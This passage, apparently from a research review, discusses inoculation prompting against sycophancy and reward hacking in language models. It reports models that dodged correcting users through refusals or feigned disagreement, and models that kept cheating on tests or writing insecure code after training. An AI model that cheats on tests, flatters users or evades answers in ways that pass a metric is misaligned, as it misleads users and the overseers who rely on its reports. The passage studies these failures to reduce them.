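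Prompts placed after the user's message reduced sycophantic agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, and the best prompt reduced it by 55.3 points. But the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of replies in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, appeared to disagree but kept the user's wrong number, or avoided committing to an answer.

The original experiment could not have revealed this, because it counted how often the model confirmed a wrong answer and measured mathematical ability only on problems where the user had not suggested an answer. A model that evaded every wrong suggestion would have looked honest and competent.

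The result is less surprising given that the user was right in every example in the original set-up, so the model never saw a correction. Inoculation can weaken the lesson that users are always right, but it cannot teach the model to correct them if the data contain no examples of this. The workshop paper concludes that sycophancy is too broad a target and that developers should address its component behaviours separately. An obvious next test is to add a few clean examples of corrections, as stratified inoculation would.

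### Containing the spread or stopping the harm

A broader objection is that inoculation limits how far the harm generalises but does not remove it. Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code while their wider misbehaviour declined. In the Anthropic study, inoculated models still cheated on nearly half of the tests when a prompt told them not to. Tying a behaviour to a context helps only if that context is rare in use. A software-writing agent regularly works with tests, graders and half-finished code, and any of these could resemble the training environment enough to trigger the cheating again.

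The near-complete suppression in *Countdown-Code* seems to contradict this, but that experiment used only one kind of puzzle and one loophole. Production environments vary far more, so a single sentence may be a weak signal among the many other cues that accompany cheating.

Anthropic recommends inoculation as a backstop for cheats that get past other safeguards, and its proponents do not claim that it makes a flawed reward safe. On this view, a model that cheats on tests but does not also sabotage research is an improvement. Wichers and colleagues add that the developer has to know the unwanted behaviour beforehand to ask for it, and that longer training can erode the effect. Recontextualisation is the better choice for a developer whose main worry is the cheating itself, especially when the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating. In small experiments, this approach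 often prevented the model from learning the cheats at all.
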